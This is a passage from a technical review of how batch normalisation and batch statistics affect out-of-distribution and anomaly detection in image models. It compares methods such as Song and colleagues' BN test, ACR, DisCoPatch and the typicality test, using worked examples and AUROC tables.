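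However, Song and colleagues are wrong to say that training would lead to γ = 1 in this example. Their formula gives the training data a log-likelihood of −2.34 − γ²/2, which is highest when γ = 0. The layer would then ignore x₁, and the two modes would give the same result. The example shows how batch statistics can expose a change in variance if later calculations depend on the normalised value, but it doesn't show that training creates this dependence. The evidence for that comes from the experiments with real images.

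### Learning what a batch looks like

Song and colleagues also offer a more general explanation. In training mode, the density that a model assigns to an image depends on the rest of the batch. They write it as p̃(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ), where x₋ⱼ stands for all the images except xⱼ, and show that it still integrates to 1 over xⱼ when the other images stay fixed. It can therefore be read as a conditional probability density. Training maximises the sum

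Σⱼ log p̃(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ)

Statisticians call this a pseudo-log-likelihood, a substitute for the log-likelihood of the whole batch. For two images, the joint log-likelihood is log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁), and the pseudo-log-likelihood replaces the first term with log p(x₁ | x₂).

On this reading, a generative model with BN learns what a batch of training images looks like. For a model trained only on CIFAR-10, a single house number may be a likely image, but a batch of 64 house numbers is very unlikely. Evaluation mode discards this information because it treats every image as independent.

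The argument is exact only in the limit of large batches. To show that one joint distribution can have all these conditional densities, Song and colleagues assume a batch so large that a single image no longer affects its statistics, but their experiments used batches of 64.

### Testing an image among its companions

To turn this into a score for one image, Song and colleagues place it in a batch of size b with other test images and some training images. The test images, including the one being scored, make up a share r of the batch. The rest of the procedure is:

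1. Estimate S_r(x), the average log-likelihood of the image x over many such batches, for r = 0.1 and for r = 0.9.
2. Compute the change Δ(x) = |S₀.₁(x) − S₀.₉(x)|.
3. Count how many training images have a change no larger than Δ(x). A high count suggests an outlier.

With b = 64, the batch contains about five other test images at the lower share and about 57 at the higher one. The lower share gives nearly the same result as evaluation mode, and the higher share gives a result close to that of training mode.

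They compared this test with three others. One uses the likelihood alone, and another flags likelihoods that rank unusually high or unusually low among those of the training data. The third, the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC), trains several models and penalises images on which their likelihoods disagree. Besides RealNVP, they used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, and PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones. The table gives the AUROC:

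| Training data and model | Outliers | Likelihood | Rank | WAIC | BN test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, RealNVP | Rotated clothing | 76% | 64% | 99% | 99% |
| | Digits | 10% | 78% | 24% | 100% |
| | Omniglot characters | 5% | 86% | 97% | 100% |
| | Japanese characters | 47% | 45% | 63% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VAE | Rotated clothing | 73% | 61% | 94% | 97% |
| | Digits | 13% | 73% | 56% | 100% |
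| | Omniglot characters | 0% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| | Japanese characters | 55% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, RealNVP | Rotated CIFAR-10 | 87% | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| | House numbers | 7% | 86% | 16% | 100% |
| | ImageNet | 51% | 50% | 58% | 98% |
| | LSUN scenes | 70% | 58% | 60% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++ | Rotated CIFAR-10 | 77% | 67% | 90% | 99% |
| | House numbers | 10% | 86% | 9% | 99% |
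| | ImageNet | 51% | 49% | 66% | 89% |
| | LSUN scenes | 72% | 60% | 78% | 98% |

The most striking case is the Japanese characters, whose likelihoods in evaluation mode are almost the same as those of clothing. Tests based on likelihood or rank therefore perform close to chance, but the BN test separates the characters from the clothing almost perfectly. Rank tests also have a more basic weakness, which Song and colleagues exploited to fool them by generating outliers whose likelihoods lay near the middle of the training data's range.

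But these results depend on the other images in the batch. All the test images in a batch came from the same source, either a single outlier dataset or the normal data. The method could therefore use up to 57 other images from the same source when scoring each image, and much of what it measured was a property of the group. In a test set that mixed normal images and outliers, both would be batched with the same mixture, and a normal image's likelihood could also change. Song and colleagues expected the method to work even if outliers were only a small part of the test data. They tried smaller values of r, with weaker results, but they filled the rest of the batch with training images, so all the test images in it still came from one source.

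Sun and colleagues called this kind of requirement, access to a batch of outliers, a "strong and impractical assumption". To use the BN test, someone must know that the images belong together, but not that they are outliers. That assumption is reasonable for a day's scans from one machine or a folder of images from one supplier, but not for a public service where each image comes from a different person.

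### Measuring an input against the majority

Li and colleagues start from the opposite kind of batch, in which most inputs are normal and a few may not be. Their simplest detector has no learned parameters. It normalises each feature of an input by the batch statistics, then adds up the squares:

Sᵢ = ‖(xᵢ − μ)/σ‖²

In the earlier mixture with m = 6, when outliers make up 10% of the batch, the average score is 7.1 for outliers and 0.32 for in-distribution inputs. If outliers make up 90% of the batch, these averages swap.

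The main advantage of this score is that it adapts to the test batch. As in the earlier scanner example, batch statistics cancel a change that every image shares, so the detector can look for odd scans without flagging all of them. But the score can only rank inputs within a batch. Unlike Song and colleagues' test, it cannot detect that a whole batch has changed, because the squared normalised values of each feature always average 1 over the batch. The scores therefore always average the number of features, even if every input is an outlier.

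Distances between raw pixels are rarely useful, because normal images don't cluster around their average. Li and colleagues therefore train a network to produce features that cluster around their average for normal images, a method they call Adaptive Centered Representations (ACR). They assume that related datasets are available for training, that test inputs arrive in batches, and that most inputs in each batch are normal.

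They defend the assumption about the majority with a bound on how often a random batch would break it. If a fraction p of all inputs are outliers, with p below one half, the chance that at least half of a batch of B are outliers is at most

exp(−2B(0.5 − p)²)

For p = 0.1 and B = 60, the bound is less than one in 200 million. For p = 0.3 and B = 16, it is 28%, which is not very reassuring. The bound also assumes that the inputs in a batch are independent draws, which would be false if a broken machine produced a long run of faulty parts.

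### Training on many tasks

ACR's training data consist of K distributions, P₁ to P_K, such as different classes of image or different years of network traffic. Each defines a separate task in which its own inputs are normal. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the tasks:

(1/K) Σⱼ E[L(S_θ(x_B))], with the batch x_B drawn from Pⱼ

To provide outliers, Li and colleagues replace Pⱼ with a mixture that takes a share π of its inputs from Pⱼ and the rest from the other training distributions. With π = 0.8 and a batch of 60, about 48 images might be dogs and 12 might come from other classes. The loss for the batch is

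L = (1/B) Σᵢ [(1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ + yᵢAᵢ]

where yᵢ is 0 for a normal input and 1 for an outlier, and Aᵢ is a score that should be small for outliers. In one version, the network is a deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which turns each input into a point and uses its squared distance from a fixed centre as the score S. Aᵢ is then 1/Sᵢ. An outlier at a squared distance of 4 adds 0.25 to the sum, while one at 0.5 adds 2, so training pushes outliers away from the centre and pulls normal inputs towards it.

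The same dog is normal in one batch and an outlier in another, so no score that depends on the image alone can be right both times. Li and colleagues work out what happens if the network ignores the batch. An image at squared distance s then has an expected loss proportional to

πs + (1 − π)/s

This is lowest at s = √((1 − π)/π), which is 0.5 for π = 0.8. The network can reach this minimum by putting every image at the same distance from the centre, which makes it useless as a detector. With BN, an image's position depends on its batch, so the network can do better by placing each batch's majority near the centre.

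Their experiments support this, since detection worked only when BN was present during both training and testing. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, layer, instance and group normalisation all gave an AUROC of 50% to 51%, compared with 99.1% for BN. Adding one BN layer at the end raised all three to at least 98%. Omniglot is an easy dataset, though. On CIFAR-100 with added noise, using BN in only one of the four possible positions gave at most 68.9%, compared with 85.9% for all four.

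### What the generalisation bound leaves open

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the average loss can be on a new distribution P* than on the training distributions. Let Pᶻ be the distribution of features after the last BN layer. If the loss is never more than C, then

|loss on P* − average training loss| ≤ C × ‖P*ᶻ − (1/K) Σⱼ Pⱼᶻ‖_TV

The last factor is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no values in common.

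The bound would guarantee success on new tasks if BN made this distance small, but Li and colleagues leave that question for future work. They argue that BN gives all the distributions the same mean and variance, so the distance should be small if those two numbers describe most of each distribution. But distributions can share a mean and variance and still be very different. The two pure batches in the earlier example did, and they had no values in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1. The bound then guarantees only that the two losses differ by at most C, which is already true because both lie between 0 and C.

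Two further assumptions weaken the result. The theorem requires a bounded loss, but 1/S has no upper limit as an outlier approaches the centre. Li and colleagues rely on this unbounded penalty elsewhere to explain why the network can't put every input at the centre. The proof also assumes batches large enough for their statistics to be effectively constant, so it can't be used to choose a batch size. Because the theorem concerns average loss, even a tight bound would not directly guarantee a good AUROC.

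### Results on images, defects and network traffic

Li and colleagues first tested ACR on noisy CIFAR-100 images, with one class as normal and the other classes as outliers. When 10% of the images were outliers, ACR with deep SVDD had an AUROC of 85.9%. CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, had 82.3% when given a written description of the normal class. On scans of body organs, which CLIP's training data probably covered less well, ACR had 76.3% and CLIP had 51.5%. The organ test is stronger evidence that ACR can adapt to something new, because the organs were absent from ACR's training data, while only the noise was new in the CIFAR-100 test.

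The same idea did not help an ordinary pre-trained classifier. Li and colleagues measured the distance of a ResNet-152's features from the origin on the noisy CIFAR-100 images. At the same outlier share, the AUROC was 73.2% with running statistics but only 61.2% with batch statistics. Switching a deployed network to training mode is therefore not enough, because the network has to learn how to use the batch as evidence.

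The experiments on industrial defects used MVTec AD, which has 15 categories of object and texture, such as bottles and wood. ACR was trained on 14 categories and tested on the remaining one. A pre-trained network first turned each image into a 14 by 14 grid of feature vectors. Each ACR batch then contained the vectors from one position in all the images, such as the top-left corner of every wooden board. Grouping vectors by position requires the images to be roughly aligned. It also makes it easier to meet the assumption that most of each batch is normal, since a defect usually covers only a small part of an image.

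If no image has a defect at a given position, a relative score would exaggerate the harmless differences there. To prevent this, Li and colleagues added synthetic vectors with random noise to the test batch, which made the real vectors look normal by comparison. They then discarded the synthetic vectors' scores.

ACR had an AUROC of 92.5% at finding defective pixels, compared with 85.1% for WinCLIP, a method based on CLIP. WinCLIP was better at deciding whether a whole image had a defect, with 91.8% against 85.8%. ACR used the highest pixel score as the image's score, so one false alarm could make a good image look defective. Li and colleagues chose their settings using half of the bottle test images and used the same settings for the other categories.

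AnoShift, a record of network traffic from 2006 to 2015, tests whether ACR can keep up with gradual change. The models learned from normal traffic up to 2010, with each year as a separate task, and then looked for attacks in later years. These are the AUROCs when attacks made up 10% of the test data:

| Method | 2011–2015 | 2014–2015 only |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 70.8% | 45.1% |
| Deep SVDD | 62.5% | 34.7% |
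| ACR with deep SVDD | 72.5% | 60.4% |
| Neural transformation learning | 57.1% | 41.0% |
| ACR with neural transformation learning | 73.1% | 62.3% |

In the last two years, all the older methods did worse than guessing. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers had made their traffic resemble normal traffic, so models of the old normal traffic ranked attacks as more normal than the new normal traffic. ACR did better than guessing, but its AUROC of 62% is a weak basis for blocking traffic. Over all five years, it beat nearest neighbours by only about two points.

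ACR can also be used without collecting a new batch for each decision. Li and colleagues suggest computing the means and variances from a collection of recent inputs and then keeping them fixed, as Nado and colleagues did with their first test batch.

### Comparing test images without batch normalisation

Later detectors for industrial and medical images use the batch more directly. *MuSc-V2* (2025) has unlabelled images score one another, on the principle that a normal patch has close matches in many other images and a defect has few. *Toward Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Medical Images* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of score. For a feature vector v from one scan, find the distance to the nearest feature vector in each of the other B − 1 scans. Sort these distances from smallest to largest, and average the K smallest:

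a(v) = (1/K) Σₜ d₍ₜ₎(v), for t = 1 to K

Suppose K = 2 and there are four other scans. A piece of healthy tissue with distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.1 gets a score of 0.25, while a lesion with distances of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 gets 1.1. Healthy tissue only needs to resemble K of the other scans. A mean and variance cannot describe several kinds of normal tissue as easily.

If one other scan has the same lesion, the smallest distance is 0.1 instead of 1.0, and the lesion's score falls to 0.65. *Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI with 2D Foundation Models* (2026) calls these repeated cases "consistent anomalies" and describes a method, CoDeGraph, that looks for groups of scans with matching anomalies and leaves out the suspicious vectors.

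*SubspaceAD* (2026) instead fits one low-dimensional subspace to the patches of the whole test set and scores each patch by how much of it the subspace cannot reproduce. Because common patterns determine the subspace, a few similar defects are less likely to make each other look normal than under nearest-neighbour matching. The method achieved an image-level AUROC of 96.6% on MVTec AD, almost 11 points above ACR.

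These results strengthen the case for using the batch but weaken the case for doing so with BN. The comparison is not quite equal because the methods need different amounts of test data. According to *Bridge Feature Matching and Cross-Modal Alignment with Mutual-filtering for Zero-shot Anomaly Detection* (2025), ACR used 16 test images at a time, whereas MuSc, the predecessor of MuSc-V2, needed the entire test set. SubspaceAD also used the entire test set of each category. A factory that must accept or reject each part within seconds can't wait to collect a full test set.

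### A batch made from one image

DisCoPatch avoids waiting for other images by building a batch from a single one. At test time, it takes 64 random patches of 64 by 64 pixels from a 256 by 256 image and processes them together, so the batch can't mix normal images with outliers. An earlier version that used whole images needed each batch to be entirely normal or entirely outliers, which an operator can't arrange without already knowing which images are outliers.

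The detector is a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from artificial ones. Caetano and colleagues train it together with a VAE on ImageNet, without class labels. In each training step:

1. The VAE compresses real patches and reconstructs them.
2. It also generates new patches from random codes.
3. The discriminator learns to give real patches a high score and both kinds of artificial patch a low one.
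4. The VAE learns to make its patches more realistic, partly by trying to fool the discriminator.

VAE reconstructions are usually blurry and lack fine detail. Generated images often have errors in fine detail that look like added noise. By learning to reject both, the discriminator should learn how much fine detail real images have. As the VAE improves, the differences from real images shrink, so the discriminator has to become more sensitive to them. After training, Caetano and colleagues discard the VAE and use only the discriminator.

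BN uses batch statistics in both training and testing. During training, a batch of real patches comes from many images, and the discriminator processes real, reconstructed and generated patches in separate passes, so each kind has its own mean and variance. At test time, a modified layer called PatchNorm2D keeps BN's learned scale and shift but computes each image's statistics only from the activations of its own patches. A graphics processor can then handle several images at once without mixing their statistics. Each image's score is the average of its patch scores.

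DisCoPatch therefore meets the main demand of those who want to judge each input on its own, which is that no other user's image can change the result. Its score can still vary with the random choice of patches, but an engineer can hold that choice constant. However, it doesn't use evidence from other test images, so unlike ACR, it can't infer from the batch that a new product has become normal.

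### How DisCoPatch performed

Caetano and colleagues tested DisCoPatch with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. They used two sets of near outliers, three sets of far outliers, and ImageNet-C, whose corrupted images they counted as outliers. The table gives the average AUROC for different numbers of patches. NNGuide uses nearest neighbours among training features, and MOODv2 uses a large transformer.

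| Method | Near outliers | Far outliers | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% | 83.3% |
| NNGuide with a RegNet | 89.2% | 97.8% | 78.5% |
| MOODv2 | 88.9% | 97.1% | 70.5% |
| DisCoPatch, 4 patches | 90.3% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| DisCoPatch, 16 patches | 94.3% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| DisCoPatch, 64 patches | 95.1% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| DisCoPatch, 512 patches | 95.3% | 96.8% | 97.4% |

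The 97.2% figure for covariate shift comes from the results tables. Caetano and colleagues give 95.5% in the abstract and conclusion of the conference version, without explaining the difference. Both figures are higher than those of the other detectors they tested.

Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 patches. An image of this size fits only 16 patches without overlap, so 64 random ones must cover much of it several times. The extra patches make the average steadier but add little new information.

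DisCoPatch is also small and fast. It takes up 25 MB and processed each image in 1.56 milliseconds on a laptop-class machine, compared with 9 to 31 milliseconds for the other detectors. However, it did not lead on every measure. On NINCO, one of the sets of near outliers, it had a slightly higher AUROC than NNGuide with a RegNet (94.3% against 93.7%) but a worse FPR95 (39.0% against 28.9%).

The result on covariate shift is an advantage only if the system should reject corrupted images. By Zhang and colleagues' standard, a system should accept a blurry dog, but DisCoPatch would often flag it. It would also flag many images that Schneider and colleagues' adapted classifiers could still recognise. DisCoPatch never learns the classes, so it may detect even new objects partly by differences in texture, processing or image quality. A new kind of animal photographed and processed exactly like the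 training images would be a harder test.

### How much the batch statistics contributed

To find out whether DisCoPatch needs BN, Caetano and colleagues replaced it in the discriminator and trained the system again. These are the average AUROCs with 64 patches:

| Normaliser | Near outliers | Far outliers | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 85.0% | 81.0% | 78.5% |
| Instance | 92.8% | 93.7% | 86.2% |
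| Batch | 95.1% | 96.6% | 97.2% |

Instance normalisation treats each patch separately, so it removes differences in a channel's average level between patches. BN over the whole image preserves these differences, such as the contrast between a patch of bright sky and one of dark grass. This could help the discriminator recognise unusual lighting or contrast. During training, BN also lets the discriminator compare patches from many different images.

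BN's advantage over instance normalisation was 11.0 points for covariate shift but only 2.3 for near outliers. Even with instance normalisation, the discriminator had a higher AUROC on near outliers than any rival detector. Most of DisCoPatch's success with unfamiliar classes therefore seems to come from training against the VAE's imperfect images, while shared statistics matter much more for detecting corruption.

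## Whether a batch made only of outliers hides or reveals them

In several experiments, batches made only of outliers were easier to detect with batch statistics than with running ones. In one, Song and colleagues saw likelihood collapse when they switched generative models to training mode. Two others used an ordinary classifier and a version of DisCoPatch that scores whole images. The one-channel example suggests the opposite result, because BN with batch statistics moves a batch of outliers centred on 6 back to zero, so the batch should look normal.

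### Outliers normalised by their own statistics

Sun and colleagues blamed overconfidence partly on running statistics that do not fit the outliers. To test this, they took their ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, and normalised the outliers by statistics from a batch of outliers. These are the AUROCs of the energy score, with those of the ReAct cap for comparison:

| Outliers | Running statistics | Running statistics and cap | Outliers' own statistics |
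|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95% | 96.22% | 99.59% |
| SUN | 85.89% | 94.20% | 99.09% |
| Places | 82.86% | 91.58% | 98.32% |
| Textures | 85.99% | 89.80% | 91.43% |

Sun and colleagues appear to have swapped the SUN and Places headings in their results for this test. The running-statistics figures under each heading match those for the other dataset in their main results. The table above uses the labels from the main results. Detection improves greatly on both datasets under either labelling.

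With running statistics, the detector ranked about one in ten pairs of an iNaturalist photograph and an ImageNet photograph in the wrong order. With the outliers' own statistics, it misranked about one in 250. Results on Textures improved much less, so mismatched statistics explain only part of the difficulty with that dataset.

Sun and colleagues call this test an oracle because it needs known outliers. But a network in training mode would do much the same thing if every batch contained only outliers or only in-distribution images. It would normalise each batch by that batch's own statistics. For a large batch of in-distribution images, these would be nearly the same as the statistics of the training data.

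### Whole images in pure batches

Caetano and colleagues trained a version of DisCoPatch on whole ImageNet images instead of patches. They then scored test images with the same weights, first using running statistics and then using the statistics of the test batch. Each batch contained either only in-distribution images or only outliers.

| Statistics | Near outliers, AUROC | Near outliers, FPR95 | Far outliers, AUROC | Far outliers, FPR95 |
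|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 38.4% | 98.0% | 34.5% | 98.1% |
| Batch of 1 | 64.9% | 87.4% | 70.9% | 71.2% |
| Batch of 16 | 90.2% | 55.5% | 91.1% | 40.0% |
| Batch of 32 | 95.7% | 28.6% | 93.4% | 36.2% |
| Batch of 64 | 99.3% | 2.2% | 96.1% | 23.8% |
| Batch of 128 | 99.8% | 0.3% | 97.4% | 17.0% |
| Batch of 256 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 12.5% |

Caetano and colleagues conclude that the discriminator had learned a shortcut, relying on the statistics of the batch instead of the running averages. This is likely because the discriminator processed real, reconstructed and generated images in separate passes during training, so each training batch contained only one kind of image too. The running averages combined all three kinds and may have fitted none of them well, as happened with Irpan's two datasets.

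This makes the first row a poor guide to running statistics in general. An AUROC of 38.4% is also worse than guessing, so the discriminator usually rated outliers as more realistic than ImageNet photographs. Reversing the score would give 61.6%, not far below the 64.9% for a batch of one, but an engineer would need some known outliers to know to reverse it.

Other images play no part in the change from running statistics to a batch of one, since a single image supplies all the values. Only the rise from 64.9% to 100.0% comes from larger batches. Some of that rise may come from better estimates of the mean and variance, because Caetano and colleagues trained this version with batches of 660.

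### Why re-centring can hide outliers from one detector and reveal them to another

The detector in the one-channel example flags values far from zero, so re-centring the activations removes the evidence of an outlier. With the softmax and energy scores, large activations usually make an input look familiar, so re-centring can make an outlier look less familiar.

A small example with two channels shows both effects. In the training data, the two activations are either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), with equal frequency. The network has two classes. The logit for one is the sum of the normalised activations, and the logit for the other is the negative of that sum. The outliers are (7, 5) and (5, 7), also with equal frequency. In a batch of outliers, each channel has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalising with batch statistics turns the outliers into (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

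| Inputs | Distance from zero | Logits | Highest class probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, either mode | 1.41 | 2 and −2 | 98.2% | −2.02 |
| Outliers, running statistics | 8.60 | 12 and −12 | almost 100% | −12.00 |
| Outliers, batch statistics | 1.41 | 0 and 0 | 50% | −0.69 |

A distance-based detector catches every outlier with running statistics but doesn't separate them from normal inputs with batch statistics. The energy score ranks every outlier as more familiar than the training data with running statistics, and as less familiar with batch statistics.

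The second result depends on how the outliers' channels vary together. If the outliers were (7, 7) and (5, 5), normalising with batch statistics would turn them into (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and no later layer could distinguish them from the training data. Re-centring helps a confidence score detect outliers only if their pattern is still unfamiliar after each channel has a normal mean and variance.

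Sun and colleagues demonstrated the first half of this explanation. When they normalised the outliers using the outliers' own statistics, the sharp peaks in the penultimate layer disappeared, and the energy scores of outliers and normal images overlapped much less. The second half is a conjecture that fits the results, but neither Sun and colleagues nor Caetano and colleagues measured whether the remaining difference lies in how the channels vary together.

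Nado and colleagues provide indirect support. They compared the penultimate activations of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 training images and on corrupted images. With running statistics, the activations of corrupted images often fell outside the range seen in training. Batch statistics brought them back into that range, where they seemed to land in a region where the classifier is uncertain. Nado and colleagues point out that the shift could have done harm if it had moved them to a region where the classifier is confident.

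Their evidence was that batch statistics consistently gave a lower Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. But a lower score can come from more correct answers as well as from more appropriate doubt, and all their images belonged to known classes. Images from an unknown class have no correct answer for the model to recover, so the experiment does not show what it would predict for them.

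### Pure batches when the network keeps adapting

The newest evidence is less favourable to batch statistics. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, gave adapting networks one, two or three outlier batches in a row between batches of known images. The known images came from ImageNet-C. The outliers came from ImageNet-O and showed unfamiliar classes that resemble familiar ones, such as garlic bread, which looks rather like a hot dog. Each batch contained 64 images, all corrupted at the highest severity level.

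The table gives AUROCs for five adaptation methods on a ResNet-50 with BN. SAR skips inputs with high entropy or unstable gradients. The first two columns have the same overall number of outliers, so comparing them shows the effect of separating the two kinds of image.

| Method | Half of every batch outliers | One outlier batch between normal batches | Three outlier batches between normal batches |
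|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 42.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| OSTTA | 43.0% | 44.1% | 38.8% |
| UniEnt with Tent | 50.1% | 50.3% | 50.6% |
| SoTTA | 47.1% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| SAR | 41.0% | 40.4% | 36.7% |

Pure batches helped OSTTA and UniEnt very slightly and made the other three worse. None of the methods did noticeably better than guessing, and longer runs of outliers usually lowered the AUROC further. If pure batches always revealed outliers, the values in the second column would have been far higher than those in the first.

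However, this was a hard test for any detector based on confidence. Without adaptation, the network had an AUROC of only 43.5% and an accuracy of 18.2% on the known images. The outliers may also resemble the known classes so closely that little unfamiliar pattern remains after normalisation.

The methods also changed the network's weights as they ran. Tent, for example, raises the network's confidence on whatever it receives, so during a run of outliers it reverses the loss of confidence that would expose them. Li and Shelhamer looked for this effect during the first pass through outliers in runs of two batches. The average loss fell by 0.0182 on outliers and by 0.0035 on known images, which they interpret as growing confidence on the outliers. Both changes were small compared with their standard deviations, 0.17 and 0.26.

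Damage to the classifier does not fully explain the low AUROC. With single outlier batches, Tent's accuracy on known images fell to 5.7%. OSTTA's rose to 37.8%, about twice the original network's, but its AUROC was still only 44.1%. Li and Shelhamer leave open whether normalisation or the weight updates cause the results in pure batches. Running the same sequence with batch statistics and frozen weights would help separate the two effects.

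### A pure batch gives away the label

If each batch contains only outliers or only normal images, identifying one image also identifies all the others in its batch. A detector can therefore combine weak evidence from all 64 images in a batch and apply the result to each of them, while a detector that scores one image at a time has only a sixty-fourth of that evidence.

Pure batches can arise by accident. If a benchmark's code scores one dataset after another, every batch is pure, and a network left in training mode will benefit. The same network could do much worse when outliers are mixed with normal images.

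Pure batches also reduce the independent evidence in a test. A set of 5,000 outliers makes only about 20 batches of 256. An AUROC of 100.0% at this batch size therefore reflects a small number of group decisions, even though it is calculated from thousands of image scores.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, distinguish group anomaly detection, which tests whether a set of two or more inputs came from the training distribution, from point-wise anomaly detection, which tests a single input. Physicists and astronomers use group detection to look for unusual particle events and clusters of galaxies. Tests on pure batches are a form of group detection, so a fair comparison is with other detectors that receive the whole group. Song and colleagues likewise note that as the share of test images in each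 batch approaches 1, their BN test becomes a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether a whole dataset fits a distribution.

### The typicality test

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a simple group test. Like Song and colleagues' method, it is meant for outliers that look too likely. The most likely point need not be typical. For example, a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples from it lie about √3,072, or 55, from the centre. A sample at the centre would therefore be very unusual despite its very high likelihood.

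The test therefore flags a group whose average likelihood is unusual in either direction. For a group of M images, it computes

ε̂ = |(1/M) Σ (−log p(xᵢ)) − H|

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training images. To set the threshold, Nalisnick and colleagues drew 50 random groups of M images from a validation set, computed ε̂ for each, and took the 99th percentile. A group with a larger ε̂ counts as out-of-distribution.

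They tested this with Glow, a normalising flow, which they trained without normalisation layers. The table shows the share of outlier groups that the test detected. The test wrongly flagged only 1% to 2% of normal groups.

| Training data | Outliers | Groups of 2 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
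| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

In most rows, detection goes from unreliable to perfect as the group grows from 2 to 10 images, much as DisCoPatch improved with larger batches. BN cannot be the reason here, because the model scored each image separately and the test only averaged the scores.

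### What plain averaging would achieve

Caetano and colleagues did not report what would happen if they averaged their single-image scores over each pure batch, but a rough calculation is possible. Assume that the scores of normal images and outliers follow two Gaussian distributions with the same variance, and that the scores within a batch are independent. If the means are δ standard deviations apart, the AUROC for one image is Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is again the cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian. Averaging n scores divides the standard deviation by √n and leaves the means where they were, so the separation becomes δ√n. Therefore

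AUROC for n images = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUROC for one image))

For near outliers, the AUROC for one image is 64.9%, and Φ⁻¹(0.649) is 0.383. With 16 images this becomes 1.53, which gives an AUROC of 93.7%. The table compares the calculation with Caetano and colleagues' measurements:

| Batch size | Near outliers, measured | Near outliers, averaging | Far outliers, measured | Far outliers, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
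| 1 | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| 16 | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.1% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 95.7% | 98.5% | 93.4% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 96.1% | 100.0% |

Under these assumptions, plain averaging would do at least as well as batch statistics at every batch size, and clearly better on far outliers. The improvement with batch size is therefore not evidence that BN extracts more from a group than averaging does.

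By the same formula, averaging the ordinary energy scores of about five images would match Sun and colleagues' oracle result on iNaturalist, SUN and Places, and two would be enough on Textures.

The calculation probably overstates the benefit of averaging, because Caetano and colleagues' figures are themselves averages over several datasets. Suppose one set of near outliers had an AUROC of 55% for single images and another had 75%. Their average is 65%, for which the formula predicts about 94% with 16 images. Applied to each set separately, it predicts 69% and 99.7%, which average only 84%, below the measured 90.2%. Averaging also helps less if the scores in a batch are correlated. With a correlation of 0.05 between any two scores, the predicted AUROC for 64 near outliers falls from 99.9% to about 93%. A proper test would average the single-image scores over the same batches, separately for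 each dataset.

### When averages are not enough

Averaging can only help if the two kinds of input have different average scores. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-100, the typicality test flagged only about 20% of the groups, even with 150 images in each. With a model trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value as those of the faces. The average for the outliers was even closer to H than the average for new faces, so no threshold could have worked. Zhang and colleagues also created this kind of failure deliberately by doubling the contrast of the house-number images, which gave them almost the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10 images.

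Batch statistics may have an advantage in such cases. Song and colleagues' RealNVP had an AUROC of 47% on Japanese characters when it used single-image likelihoods. By the formula above, averaging 57 of these likelihoods would give at most 72%, even with the score reversed, while the BN test reached 100%. The comparison is not exact, because Song and colleagues averaged each image's result over many random batches and so used more than 57 images.

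A group test without BN can also use more than the average likelihood. Zhang and colleagues pass a group of images through a flow, fit a Gaussian to the resulting points and measure its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the flow's standard Gaussian. In one dimension, for a group with mean μ and variance σ², this is

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

Suppose a group has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.36. Its average squared value is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, the same as for a standard Gaussian, so its average log-density under that Gaussian is also the same. The KL divergence reveals the difference, because it is 0.51 instead of 0. Zhang and colleagues report a group AUROC near 100% on almost all their problems, including some where the typicality test did no better than guessing.

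That formula uses the same kind of mean and variance that BN computes for each channel and then removes from the activations. In the one-channel example, 64 outliers have a mean of about 6, while the mean of 64 normal inputs would rarely be more than 0.4 from zero. A detector could compare the batch statistics with the running statistics and flag the whole batch before BN re-centres it. This would catch the outlier batch that looked normal after BN, but it would also flag a batch of ordinary scans from a new scanner.

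## How batch size and the share of outliers change detection

Caetano and colleagues detected outliers better with larger pure batches. In mixed batches, a smaller batch gives noisier estimates of the mean and variance, and each outlier has more influence on them.

### Sampling noise and the weight of one outlier

*Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization* (2018) treats the batch mean and standard deviation as random quantities that depend on which inputs happen to share a batch. Suppose a channel has one value per image, with mean μ and variance 1 over all the data. For random batches of n images, the approximate distributions are

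batch mean ~ N(μ, 1/n)

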